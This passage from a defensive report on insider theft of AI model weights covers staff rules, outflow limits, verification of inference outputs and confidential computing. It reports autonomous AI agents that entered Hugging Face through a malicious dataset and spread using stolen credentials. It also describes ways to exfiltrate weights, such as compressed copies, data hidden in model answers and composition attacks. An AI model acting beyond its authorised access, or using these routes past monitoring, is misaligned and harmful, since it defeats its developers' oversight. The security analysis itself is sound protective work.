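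Suppose instead that each weak site's 5% comes entirely from the same contractor, so that either all five leak or none does. The weak sites then behave like a single site, and the chance of at least one leak is only 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. Removing three of them would not lower that chance, because the contractor would still work at the other two, so the developer would do better to replace the contractor.

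Real sites probably share some components, and some of these are hard to replace. Most servers contain a small chip called a baseboard management controller, which monitors temperature and power and keeps running even when the server is switched off. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of these chips. The Foundation for American Innovation also singles out the management systems that control whole clusters, because a compromise there can spread from machine to machine. Neither source presents a case in which anyone stole weights this way. But their findings mean that data centres with different owners, in different countries, may share a weakness.

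### Claude Mythos, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and restricted it to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private Discord chat group gained access the same day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The group guessed the model's online location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

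The incident combined weaknesses at two outside firms. The contractor's access was legitimate, but it let someone who knew where to look reach too much, and a leak at a different supplier revealed where to look. Either failure alone might have been harmless. The group used the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published its story, which suggests that nobody was closely checking who used the contractor's access.

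The word "leaked" in the headline overstates what Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The group used the model without authorisation, but no one has shown that it ever held the weights. Anthropic could end this use by closing the route. Anthropic found no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. A spokesperson said the incident had stayed within the vendor's environment, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. Both statements come from Anthropic, which has the most to lose, but there is no evidence against them.

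David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos, and argued that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. The first claim is plausible, although those people would have had accounts, not the model's files. The second is a guess. The group's success shows that the barrier was low, which makes it more likely that others got in too, but it doesn't show that anyone else did. For the security of weights, the incident shows only that a contractor's staff can be the weak point, even when a developer considers a model too dangerous to release.

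### Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of its production infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had been involved. No human insider took part, but the intrusion is relevant to insider theft because the agents used stolen credentials to move around, much as an insider with excessive permissions could.

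According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents entered through a malicious dataset that ran code on a data-processing machine. They then collected credentials and reached several internal clusters over a weekend. Afterwards, the company replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and changed its alarms so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The change to the alarms suggests that weekend alerts had been reaching staff too slowly.

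The intruders reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, but this is little evidence against theft, because a thief can copy a file without changing it and nobody needs to steal a public model. The sensitive files on such a site are the private ones, and on 16 July the company was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

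The disclosure therefore left open whether they had copied anyone's private weights. Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack from about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its account as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It deciphered most but not all of the encrypted material. The record is unusually detailed, but investigators can't rule out actions that left no recoverable trace.

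The incident shows how far an intruder can get from one exposed machine when that machine can reach credentials for others. It doesn't show that the weights of any leading closed model were at risk, since their developers are unlikely to keep them on a public repository. According to the reconstruction, the agents moved through other parties' systems before they attacked Hugging Face. An organization that holds private weights could be attacked in the same way, through a supplier it has never heard of.

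### Site assessments and unnamed sources

Few outsiders have inspected these sites and published what they found. Gladstone AI's report is the best known. In November 2024 its investigators, along with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals, visited a data centre that housed AI clusters for a large cloud company. The investigators also interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year.

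Harris and Harris found the security very uneven. Visitors would have had trouble photographing the computer halls, for instance, but other routes, which are blacked out in the published version, were open. One special forces operator estimated that destroying a key component of a $2 billion site could cost less than $20,000, and the data centre's own security lead said that getting it running again would take at least six months. That is alarming, but someone who can sabotage a site can't necessarily copy files from it, so the visit provides less evidence about theft than about sabotage.

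The report's most relevant evidence on weights comes from an unnamed former OpenAI researcher. He described two security flaws. One could give users access to the company's most valuable model, and the other, by his assessment, would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. He said staff had recorded the second flaw in internal documents and chat channels, but both went unfixed for months. He didn't know whether OpenAI had fixed them since. His account matches the pattern of broad permissions and poor logs, and it is specific enough for OpenAI to check against its own records. However, it rests on one person's memory, and he didn't claim that anyone had used the flaws to steal anything.

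Elsewhere, Harris and Harris report a much stronger claim, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They say insiders told them this for an earlier investigation that ended in early 2024. The claim would be very important if true, but their report identifies no stolen model, date or thief, and Bengio and colleagues, writing later, still knew of no confirmed public case. The supporting material includes a joke at one company that it was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything it did, which is good evidence that staff were worried about security but no evidence that a theft took place.

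People who describe security flaws at a current or former employer have good reasons to stay anonymous, and some of the redactions keep useful information from attackers. As a result, though, readers can't tell whether several sources saw different things or heard the same rumour. People who were unhappy with a company's security when they left may also be more willing to talk than those who thought it was fine. Because the report randomises the length of its redactions, readers can't estimate how much is missing.

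Other researchers have named more of their sources. Lee (2025) thanks five expert interviewees by name in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America. RAND names 18 of the people who helped it and says that others preferred not to be named. Readers can use these names to judge the contributors' expertise, but can't tell from them who made which claim.

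A better test is whether a different kind of evidence supports a claim. The claim that there is no common security standard passes, because the Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion by reading the standards instead of interviewing insiders. The uneven protection that Gladstone's team saw at one site is plausible, but a single visit isn't enough to tell how typical it was. The claim that thefts happen regularly rests only on what insiders said, and a developer with the right logs could do more to settle it than many more anonymous interviews would.

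## Which rules for staff reduce the risk?

The two rules that probably reduce insider theft the most are letting fewer people access the weights and requiring a second person to approve any action that could copy them. Neither depends on guessing who is disloyal. No AI company has published a test of either, so the case for them rests on arithmetic, expert judgement and failures in other organisations.

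The most detailed public list of staff rules is in RAND's description of SL3, the first of its security levels to cover insiders. The main types of rule each stop different people.

| Measure | Insider it stops best | Insider it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Anyone taken off the list, malicious or careless | Those who stay on it |
| Multi-party authorisation | A thief acting alone | Two people who collude |
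| Separation of duties | An administrator who would hide the evidence | A senior person who can overrule others |
| Vetting | An applicant with a false identity or hidden ties | Someone who turns after being hired |
| Monitoring of sensitive actions | Someone who behaves unusually | Someone who knows what sets off the alarm |
| Prompt removal of access | A former employee, or one who has changed jobs | Someone who copies files before resigning |
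| Reporting channels | A coerced employee who wants help | A careful thief who worries nobody |

### Fewer people with access

SL3 limits how many people can have each kind of access to the weights, with lower limits for more dangerous kinds. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Outside services may not access the weights.

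Sella Nevo's calculation for 50 people, extended to groups of other sizes, shows what these limits achieve. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, then for *n* people:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 1,000 people the chance is 63%. It falls to 9.5% with 100 people, 4.9% with 50 and 2% with 20. Even for a small group, the chance grows over time, reaching 22% for 50 people over five years.

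The 0.1% is invented. The calculation also assumes that the people who lose access are as likely to steal as those who keep it. But a would-be thief has a reason to keep access, so if a manager asks for volunteers to give theirs up, those who volunteer may be mostly honest people.

In August 2013, after Edward Snowden copied many secret files from the US National Security Agency, where he had worked as a contract system administrator, its director said the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90%. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had carried out only part of its wider security programme and couldn't show how far it had reduced the number of people with special access.

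### A second person

Multi-party authorisation means no one can carry out a sensitive action alone. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Every copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code that controls access to the weights, so more people have a chance to notice and block a malicious change.

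Under a two-person rule, a theft needs two willing people. Among the 50 people in the example, the chance that at least two are willing in the same year is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹ ≈ 0.12%

That is about a fortieth of the earlier 4.9%, and it is still too high, because the two would also have to find each other. But a lone thief may be able to recruit a colleague, borrow a colleague's credentials or find an approver who clicks without reading. If *q* is the chance that one of these works:

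chance of theft ≈ 0.12% + 4.76% × *q*

The 4.76% is the chance that exactly one of the 50 people is willing.

| Arrangement | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people, each able to act alone | 63% |
| 50 people, each able to act alone | 4.9% |
| 50 people, second approval always genuine | 0.12% |
| 50 people, lone thief gets approval 10% of the time | 0.6% |
| 50 people, lone thief gets approval half the time | 2.5% |

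An approval rule only halves the risk if approvers approve half of all requests without checking them. RAND would require a physical security key for each sensitive action, or whenever about a minute has passed since the last check, which is meant to prevent people from using borrowed credentials.

Collusion is harder to prevent. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws lessons for managers of nuclear sites from security failures in many fields. It cites a database in which conspiracies among insiders made up about 10% of the crimes. That figure may understate how often thieves would collude under a two-person rule, since a thief who can act alone has no reason to recruit anyone. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated groups of insiders a highly credible threat.

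Requiring two people to act together can also fail when both are honest, because thieves can coerce them both. In 2004, opening the vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers. According to Bunn and Sagan, thieves kidnapped both managers' families and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. At SL5, staff who handle sensitive material get physical protection and help from counterintelligence specialists, which addresses this kind of coercion.

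Separation of duties divides a task among people with different jobs. For example, an engineer who wants a copy of the weights needs someone else to grant permission, and neither of them can edit the log. This makes it harder for insiders to hide what they have done. The FBI lacked this separation when Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, searched its internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Trenchant made a similar mistake when it put Peter Williams in charge of investigating a leak he had caused.

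### Vetting before and during employment

SL3 requires a background check on every employee and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The first check is most useful against planted candidates and false identities. Later checks can reveal new debts, undisclosed businesses or other changes.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes going further by adapting the US government's security clearances for AI companies. Investigators would look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and might use a lie detector. Under the proposal, the government could either extend full clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs or run selected checks, such as one for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Full clearances would also let companies receive classified warnings about threats.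 The experts behind the agenda ranked the proposal tenth for cost-effectiveness, but not among their ten most important priorities.

The agenda cites Linwei Ding's conviction as evidence and describes his crime as theft for China's benefit. The judge has thrown out the espionage counts, so the case is now better evidence for closer checks on employees' outside business than for checks on their foreign loyalties.

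Government vetting has often failed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee for many years. Bunn and Sagan found that in many cases nothing suggested an employee was untrustworthy until long after hiring.

Screening produces many false alarms when spies are rare. In 2003 the US National Research Council calculated the results of a hypothetical polygraph programme for 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the ten would also fail about 1,600 loyal people. If it were set to fail only about 40 loyal people, it would catch just two spies.

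### Monitoring and false alarms

SL3 combines software that flags unusual behaviour, such as a jump in outgoing data, with security staff who review a sample of employees' interactions with the weights. RAND recommends telling employees about this monitoring, because people who expect to be checked are less likely to attempt theft.

As with other warning signs, nearly everything the software flags will be innocent. Suppose 1,000 people each carry out 20 sensitive actions a day for 250 working days, or 5 million actions a year. If the software wrongly flags one action in 1,000, it produces 5,000 false alarms a year, or 20 every working day. At the 0.1% rate used earlier, the company can expect one theft a year. If the software catches 90% of thefts, only about one alarm in 5,600 will be real.

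Cutting the group to 50 people gives analysts one alarm per working day instead of 20, so they can investigate each one properly. The ratio of real to false alarms stays the same, because thefts and false alarms fall together. A second check improves that ratio. If it dismisses 99% of false alarms and keeps 90% of real ones, the 50 people will cause two or three false alarms a year, and the two checks together will still catch 81% of thefts.

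Staff who get too many false alarms stop responding to alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of bombs. They set off several alarms and hammered on the wall of the storage building before anyone came. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been out of order for months. Bunn and Sagan report that heavily armed guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work, even though it was before dawn.

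A decoy could avoid most of these false alarms. If a company places a fake copy of the weights where no employee has a reason to go, almost any access to it is suspicious. RAND includes decoys in SL3 but says many experts consider them ineffective.

### Leavers and warnings from colleagues

Under SL3, all access permissions expire unless someone renews them. A former employee's access therefore ends even if the company forgets to revoke it, as Block did.

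Companies need to take particular care with dismissals and disputes. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 92% of cases followed a bad experience at work such as a dismissal, demotion or argument with the employer. Thieves may act earlier than saboteurs, because someone moving to a rival can copy files before resigning. Companies therefore need to review a departing employee's recent activity as well as close their account.

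In the same study, 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague before the attack, and their organisations had ignored the signs. This figure, like the warning signs in the defence study, is based only on cases of offenders, so it can't show how reliable the signs were. It does suggest that organisations often have information they don't use.

Organizations can fail to act on warning signs for ordinary reasons. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of paperwork, the army was short of psychiatrists, and his colleagues knew he would soon move to another base.

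A reporting channel has to be easy to use and lead to an investigation. RAND recommends training staff to recognise an approach from a recruiter, and having the security team stage fake attacks to see whether anyone reports them. At RAND's security level 4 (SL4), employees should also know how to report outside the company, such as to the FBI, if a senior official is involved. This may be the only staff rule that helps when the company's leaders have approved the theft.

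### Evidence that the rules work

The best numbers come from ordinary workplaces. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software to detect theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that already had it with those that didn't yet. Detectable theft fell by roughly a fifth, mainly because staff changed their behaviour rather than because thieves left. A similar fall would be much less reassuring at an AI company, because waiters steal small sums repeatedly, while someone stealing a set of weights needs to succeed only once.

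The evidence from high-security workplaces is weaker. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, a review drawing on 35 years of research, finds that organisations have got better at reducing some insider threats but that significant gaps remain. It argues for more attention to human behaviour and less reliance on technology alone. RAND says that having employees sign a statement on the consequences of a breach seems to improve compliance, and that some forms of integrity testing deter misconduct, although it is unclear how well the tests predict who will offend. Bunn and Sagan deliberately chose failures, so their cases show how a rule can fail but not how often it succeeds.

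AI companies could collect better evidence by testing themselves. At SL3, an outside team gets real employee credentials and tries to reach the weights. The test is only useful if staff don't know about it in advance. At Y-12, the guards' employer told them up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards earned "outstanding" scores and the company collected $2.2 million in bonuses, until inspectors reported the cheating in 2004.

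### Slower research and closer surveillance

Staff rules take up researchers' time, and how much depends mainly on how many actions need approval. If 50 people each need four approvals a day, and each approval takes a colleague ten minutes, that adds up to 33 hours of work a day, or about four full-time employees. If the rule covers only copies of the full weights and changes to sensitive code, there may be only a few requests a week, which would take almost no time.

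The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or company culture. *AI Security Priorities* acknowledges that overly strict vetting could slow research, put off talented applicants and leave a company dependent on a few cleared people. Many researchers would not need full access to the weights if they had restricted access through software. Companies can also drop rules that achieve nothing. Bunn and Sagan quote a security specialist's guess that at least 30% of the rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful.

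Surveillance also affects employees' private lives. Logging who opens the weights reveals very little about them, but a clearance investigation covers their debts, travel and medical treatment. Some employees may avoid seeing a doctor for fear of losing their job.

Vetting files are also valuable to people trying to recruit insiders. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. An AI company that collected similar records would create a list of its employees' weaknesses, and would have to guard it almost as carefully as the weights. Monitoring the weights is much easier to justify, and companies could reserve the more intrusive checks for the 20 or so people who can make copies.

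### Suspicion by nationality

Checks on foreign contacts burden employees born abroad the most. In 1999 US prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, over his handling of nuclear weapons data, amid suspicion that he had spied for China. Bunn and Sagan note that no court ever found that he had spied, and that the judge apologised to him for his treatment.

Bunn and Sagan also describe a case that seems to support suspicion of a whole group. In 1984, after the Indian government's violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because it would damage her reputation as a secular leader, and two of them later killed her. They conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security staff for purely political reasons. But the case is famous because it ended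 in murder, and it doesn't show how many Sikh guards stayed loyal.

Excluding foreign-born employees would also be a fairly weak protection. Suppose 1,000 people have access and 300 of them were born abroad. To favour exclusion, assume each of the 300 has a 0.3% chance of stealing the weights in a year, compared with 0.1% for each of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 80%. Removing all 300 lowers it to 50%. Limiting access to 50 people with the same mix of backgrounds lowers it to about 8% and treats everyone alike.

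Companies can also be too hesitant to act on a worrying employee. Before the 2009 Fort Hood shooting, some Army officers hesitated to discipline the gunman, Nidal Hasan, partly because they feared it would look like discrimination against a Muslim. A rule about conduct that applies to everyone, such as one against undeclared work for another company, gives managers a fairer reason to act.

### Safety concerns and the OpenAI dismissals

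Rules against sharing confidential information can also discourage employees from warning others about danger. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on safety and had discussed the risks of AI in public while at the company. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Korbak wrote in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

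The researchers gave their side in an open letter and in posts on X. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers also warned in the letter that the dismissals, and how OpenAI had talked about them, had made staff more afraid to disagree openly.

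OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes, but it did not say what information the researchers had mishandled. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

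OpenAI didn't accuse the three researchers of taking weights. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the material and the policy, and both may be partly right. Either way, colleagues who don't know what the researchers did wrong may decide that talking to any outside evaluator is too risky.

A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear at the time what they had leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. He also said the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that someone in human resources had called his worry about Chinese espionage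 racist. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

Silencing such people can make weights less safe, because they may know of security flaws like the one a former OpenAI researcher described to Gladstone AI. But a company can't let employees share whatever they like with anyone who seems well-meaning, since recruiters may pose as journalists or safety campaigners.

As a partial solution, California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious AI risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not protect reports to independent evaluators such as METR, so a company would have to decide what staff may tell them.

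An AI company could agree in advance which evaluators its researchers may talk to and what they may share, and let somebody outside management settle disputes. That wouldn't require loosening the rules that protect the weights, because an employee can describe a dangerous test result or a security flaw without handing over a copy of the model.

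## Which technical controls reduce the risk?

Most work with a model doesn't require reading the weight file, so the most useful technical controls against insiders let staff use the weights without being able to copy them, and limit how much data can leave the machines that hold them. Encryption, protected chips and guarded rooms block other routes to theft. RAND warns that more investment in one kind of defence doesn't compensate for a gap in another.

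### An inventory and central storage

A developer can list every copy of the weights, move the ones it needs to a few closely watched storage systems, and delete the rest. The storage software can record each new copy, name a person responsible for it, and delete it on a set date unless that person renews it. Regular scans of other machines can find large unregistered files.

Keeping weights only in a central store, and scanning for copies elsewhere, prevents thefts from forgotten backups and leftover checkpoints. It doesn't stop anyone who has permission to read the central store, and it makes that store a more valuable target. A scan for exact matches will also miss a compressed or retrained version, and no scan can find a copy on a disconnected drive.

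Central storage uses old, reliable technology, but it is hard to get busy research teams to delete copies of the weights and stop making private ones. Central storage also can't hold the only copies, because every group of chips that runs the model needs the weights in its memory.

### Interfaces that don't reveal the file

An interface takes requests for work on the weights and returns only the results, without letting engineers open the weights file. To fine-tune a model, for example, an engineer names the model and the training data. The system then loads the weights, trains them, saves the new version in the central store and sends back test scores.

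Researchers who study how a model works internally are harder to serve this way. They examine the numbers the model computes at each step, and enough of those numbers can reveal much about the weights. They may also need to run their own code next to the weights, so the interface has to restrict what that code can do and how much data it can send back.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models from the most capable states, sets the strictest published rules. It keeps the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", which run only cryptographically signed code that has passed testing. Nobody may write code interactively there, typing a command and seeing the result at once. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run elsewhere.

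A good interface stops ordinary researchers from copying the weights, on purpose or by accident, but it doesn't stop the administrators who maintain it, and a flaw in it could expose everything behind it. At SL4, RAND recommends that security staff keep trying to steal the weights through the interface, by hand and with automated tools. The idea is mature, since companies have long put similar interfaces in front of customer databases, but a developer has to build its own for each kind of research. Research will slow down if every small change to an experiment has to wait for testing and a signature.

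### Encryption and custody of the keys

Encryption scrambles the stored file so that nobody can read it without the key. A technician who takes home a failed drive, or a thief who finds an old backup, gets useless data. Encryption also makes deletion easier, because destroying a copy's key makes that copy unreadable wherever it is.

Once the weights are encrypted, the key becomes the thing to steal. A typical 256-bit key is 32 bytes long and fits on a slip of paper, while a 2-terabyte file is about 60 billion times larger. Anyone who already has the encrypted file needs only the key to read it. Developers can keep keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. They can also split a key between two people, which is a form of multi-party authorisation.

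Experts told RAND that some organisations give certain staff, for instance in operations or the legal department, "break glass" access to every key for emergencies or legal requests. RAND was particularly worried about this access because it bypasses many other defences and some of these staff know little about security. Its SL5 measures allow no alternative way to retrieve a key. A developer that loses the key therefore also loses that copy of the weights, so it needs another copy that is equally well guarded.

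Encrypted storage and key modules are mature products. Their main limitation is that the machine has to decrypt the weights before running the model, because chips can't run a large model on encrypted weights at a useful speed. The machine's administrator may then be able to read the weights.

### Outflow limits

An outflow limit caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights in a given time. The time needed to send a file out is:

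transfer time = file size ÷ outflow rate

A line that carries 10 gigabits a second would transfer a 2-terabyte file in about 27 minutes. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the transfer would take 200 days, or 50 days if the thief's copy is a quarter of the size.

Compression can greatly shorten the time needed to transfer stolen weights, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found. A developer therefore has to set its cap against the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief:

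highest cap = size of smallest useful copy ÷ time the transfer should take

To make a 500-gigabyte copy take a year, the cap has to be about 1.4 gigabytes a day. A developer who based the cap on the full 2 terabytes would allow 5.5 gigabytes a day, and the 500-gigabyte copy could be out in three months.

The cap also has to be high enough for legitimate work. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. The last column of the table uses that figure.

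| Outflow limit | 2-terabyte file | 500-gigabyte copy | Text users it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second (no daily cap) | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 3.6 billion |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 5 days | 3.3 million |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 50 days | 330,000 |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days | 500 days | 33,000 |

A service with 100 million such users sends out 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the whole model, so any cap loose enough for that service would let the entire model out within a day. Half an hour of video takes more than a gigabyte, so nine viewers would use up the 10-gigabyte cap. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines that send out only its own output, and adding speech and pictures elsewhere.

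These numbers may help explain why the experts RAND interviewed argued so heatedly about outflow limits. Some considered the limits incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate use, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. A research cluster whose staff need only scores and charts can work under a tight cap, but a popular public service can't.

A slow transfer also gives the developer more time to notice it. If *d* is the chance of detection on any one day, then:

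chance of finishing undetected = (1 − *d*)^days

With a 1% daily chance of detection, a 200-day theft has a 13% chance of finishing undetected and a 50-day theft has a 61% chance. Brown and colleagues assumed only 0.1% a day because a careful thief would keep the risk low. At that rate, those chances rise to 82% and 95%, so a cap without good monitoring achieves much less than the long transfer times suggest.

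The cap has to cover all outgoing lines together, because a thief may use several at once. Administrators also shouldn't be able to raise it from their desks. Thiergart and colleagues require the hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if every other safeguard fails, but they haven't settled how high it should be. Limiting the speed of a line is easy, but methods for choosing a cap that protects the weights without stopping the work are much less mature.

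Caps on outbound network traffic don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and they don't protect a copy the developer itself sent out, like the one behind the Mistral leak.

Brown and colleagues also tested two ways to make the weights themselves harder to steal over a network. First, they retrained a small model so that it would compress badly, but this made compression only 3 to 10% harder. The second defence keeps transforming the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found an easy way to undo this for a single layer, although recovering a whole model proved much harder. Their study assumes a thief who can't plug in a drive, so it provides little evidence about insiders with physical access.

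### Checking answers for hidden data

A public service has to send out answers, so a thief who controlled the servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a check for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted machine with the same model, question and seed can work out which token the software should have picked.

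The match isn't perfect, because small rounding differences between chips sometimes make two tokens about equally plausible. In the experiments this happened at only about 2% of positions. Hiding data requires a choice, so the most that one position can hide is:

hidden bits = log₂(number of tokens the check accepts)

If the check accepts only one token at a position, that position can carry no hidden data. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, while a free choice among 150,000 tokens would allow about 17. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the average is 0.02 bits per token, or roughly 0.1% of what a free choice allows.

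That calculation is a simplification. Rinberg and colleagues also measured the limit on four open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the check left less than 0.5% of the capacity available for hidden data, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200. At that rate, a service that sends out 3 terabytes a day could leak at most 15 gigabytes a day. Stealing a 2-terabyte file would take about 133 days, and stealing a 500-gigabyte copy would take about 33.

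The check takes less compute than producing the answers did, because the trusted machine can process a finished answer all at once instead of token by token. The machine can also check only a sample of the traffic. The paper gives two different false-alarm rates for its main result, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the text. In a million checks, the first rate would mean fewer than 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100.

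The method is still a research prototype, and the developer has to keep the thief from accessing the checking machine. It also covers only data hidden in answers, so it doesn't stop an insider who can copy the file another way. But it offers some protection for busy public services, where a simple cap is least practical.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. The hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read.

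The developer first needs to confirm, through an exchange called attestation, that it is sending the weights to a genuine protected machine. When the machine starts, a chip computes a short code from the software the machine is loading, and any change to the software changes the code. The chip signs the code with a secret key the manufacturer built into it. The developer's key server checks the signature and releases the key to the weights only if the software is on an approved list.

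Confidential computing is most useful against people the developer didn't hire, such as a cloud host's technicians or the administrators at a customer's site. It prevents them from reading the weights on a machine even if they control it. But it doesn't help if the approved software leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which someone combines several permitted operations to get data out, and say that current products have no way to prevent this.

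The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged that it wasn't ready for production. Commercial AI chips now offer versions of it, but with gaps relevant to insider theft. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, Thiergart and colleagues report, and manufacturers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack required physical access to the machine, which data centre technicians routinely have.

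Closing these gaps requires different AI chips that isolate their own memory, encrypt what they send to other chips and resist tampering. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, shows how a system could avoid trusting the main processor, but it is far from working across hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Physical isolation and device checks

An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network. If the weights are stored on one, a thief elsewhere can't log in with a stolen password, and an insider has to carry the data out. The site therefore needs to control what people bring in and take away.

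Storage devices are easy to hide, so searching people at the door isn't enough. It is safer to remove or block the ports these devices plug into, escort visitors, and track each drive from delivery to destruction. At SL5, RAND calls for supervising everyone with physical access, routinely inspecting devices, and disabling most of the hardware's means of communication.

Walls and racks may need shielding too. Working chips give off faint radio signals, and someone who measures these or the chips' power use can sometimes infer secrets. A thief is unlikely to collect terabytes of weights this way, but an encryption key is small enough to be a more realistic target. Current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such measurements, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 experts. The Foundation for American Innovation found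 that data centre standards rarely require enough protection against this kind of measurement, except at classified sites.

An isolated site still has official ways in and out, because somebody has to carry software updates, new data and replacement parts across the air gap. The Stuxnet software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 is believed to have crossed such a gap on a USB drive. Governments have run isolated networks for decades, so the methods are mature for offices and document stores, but they are much less mature for a huge AI cluster where technicians replace parts every day. An isolated model also can't serve the public over the internet.

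### Watermarks and fingerprints

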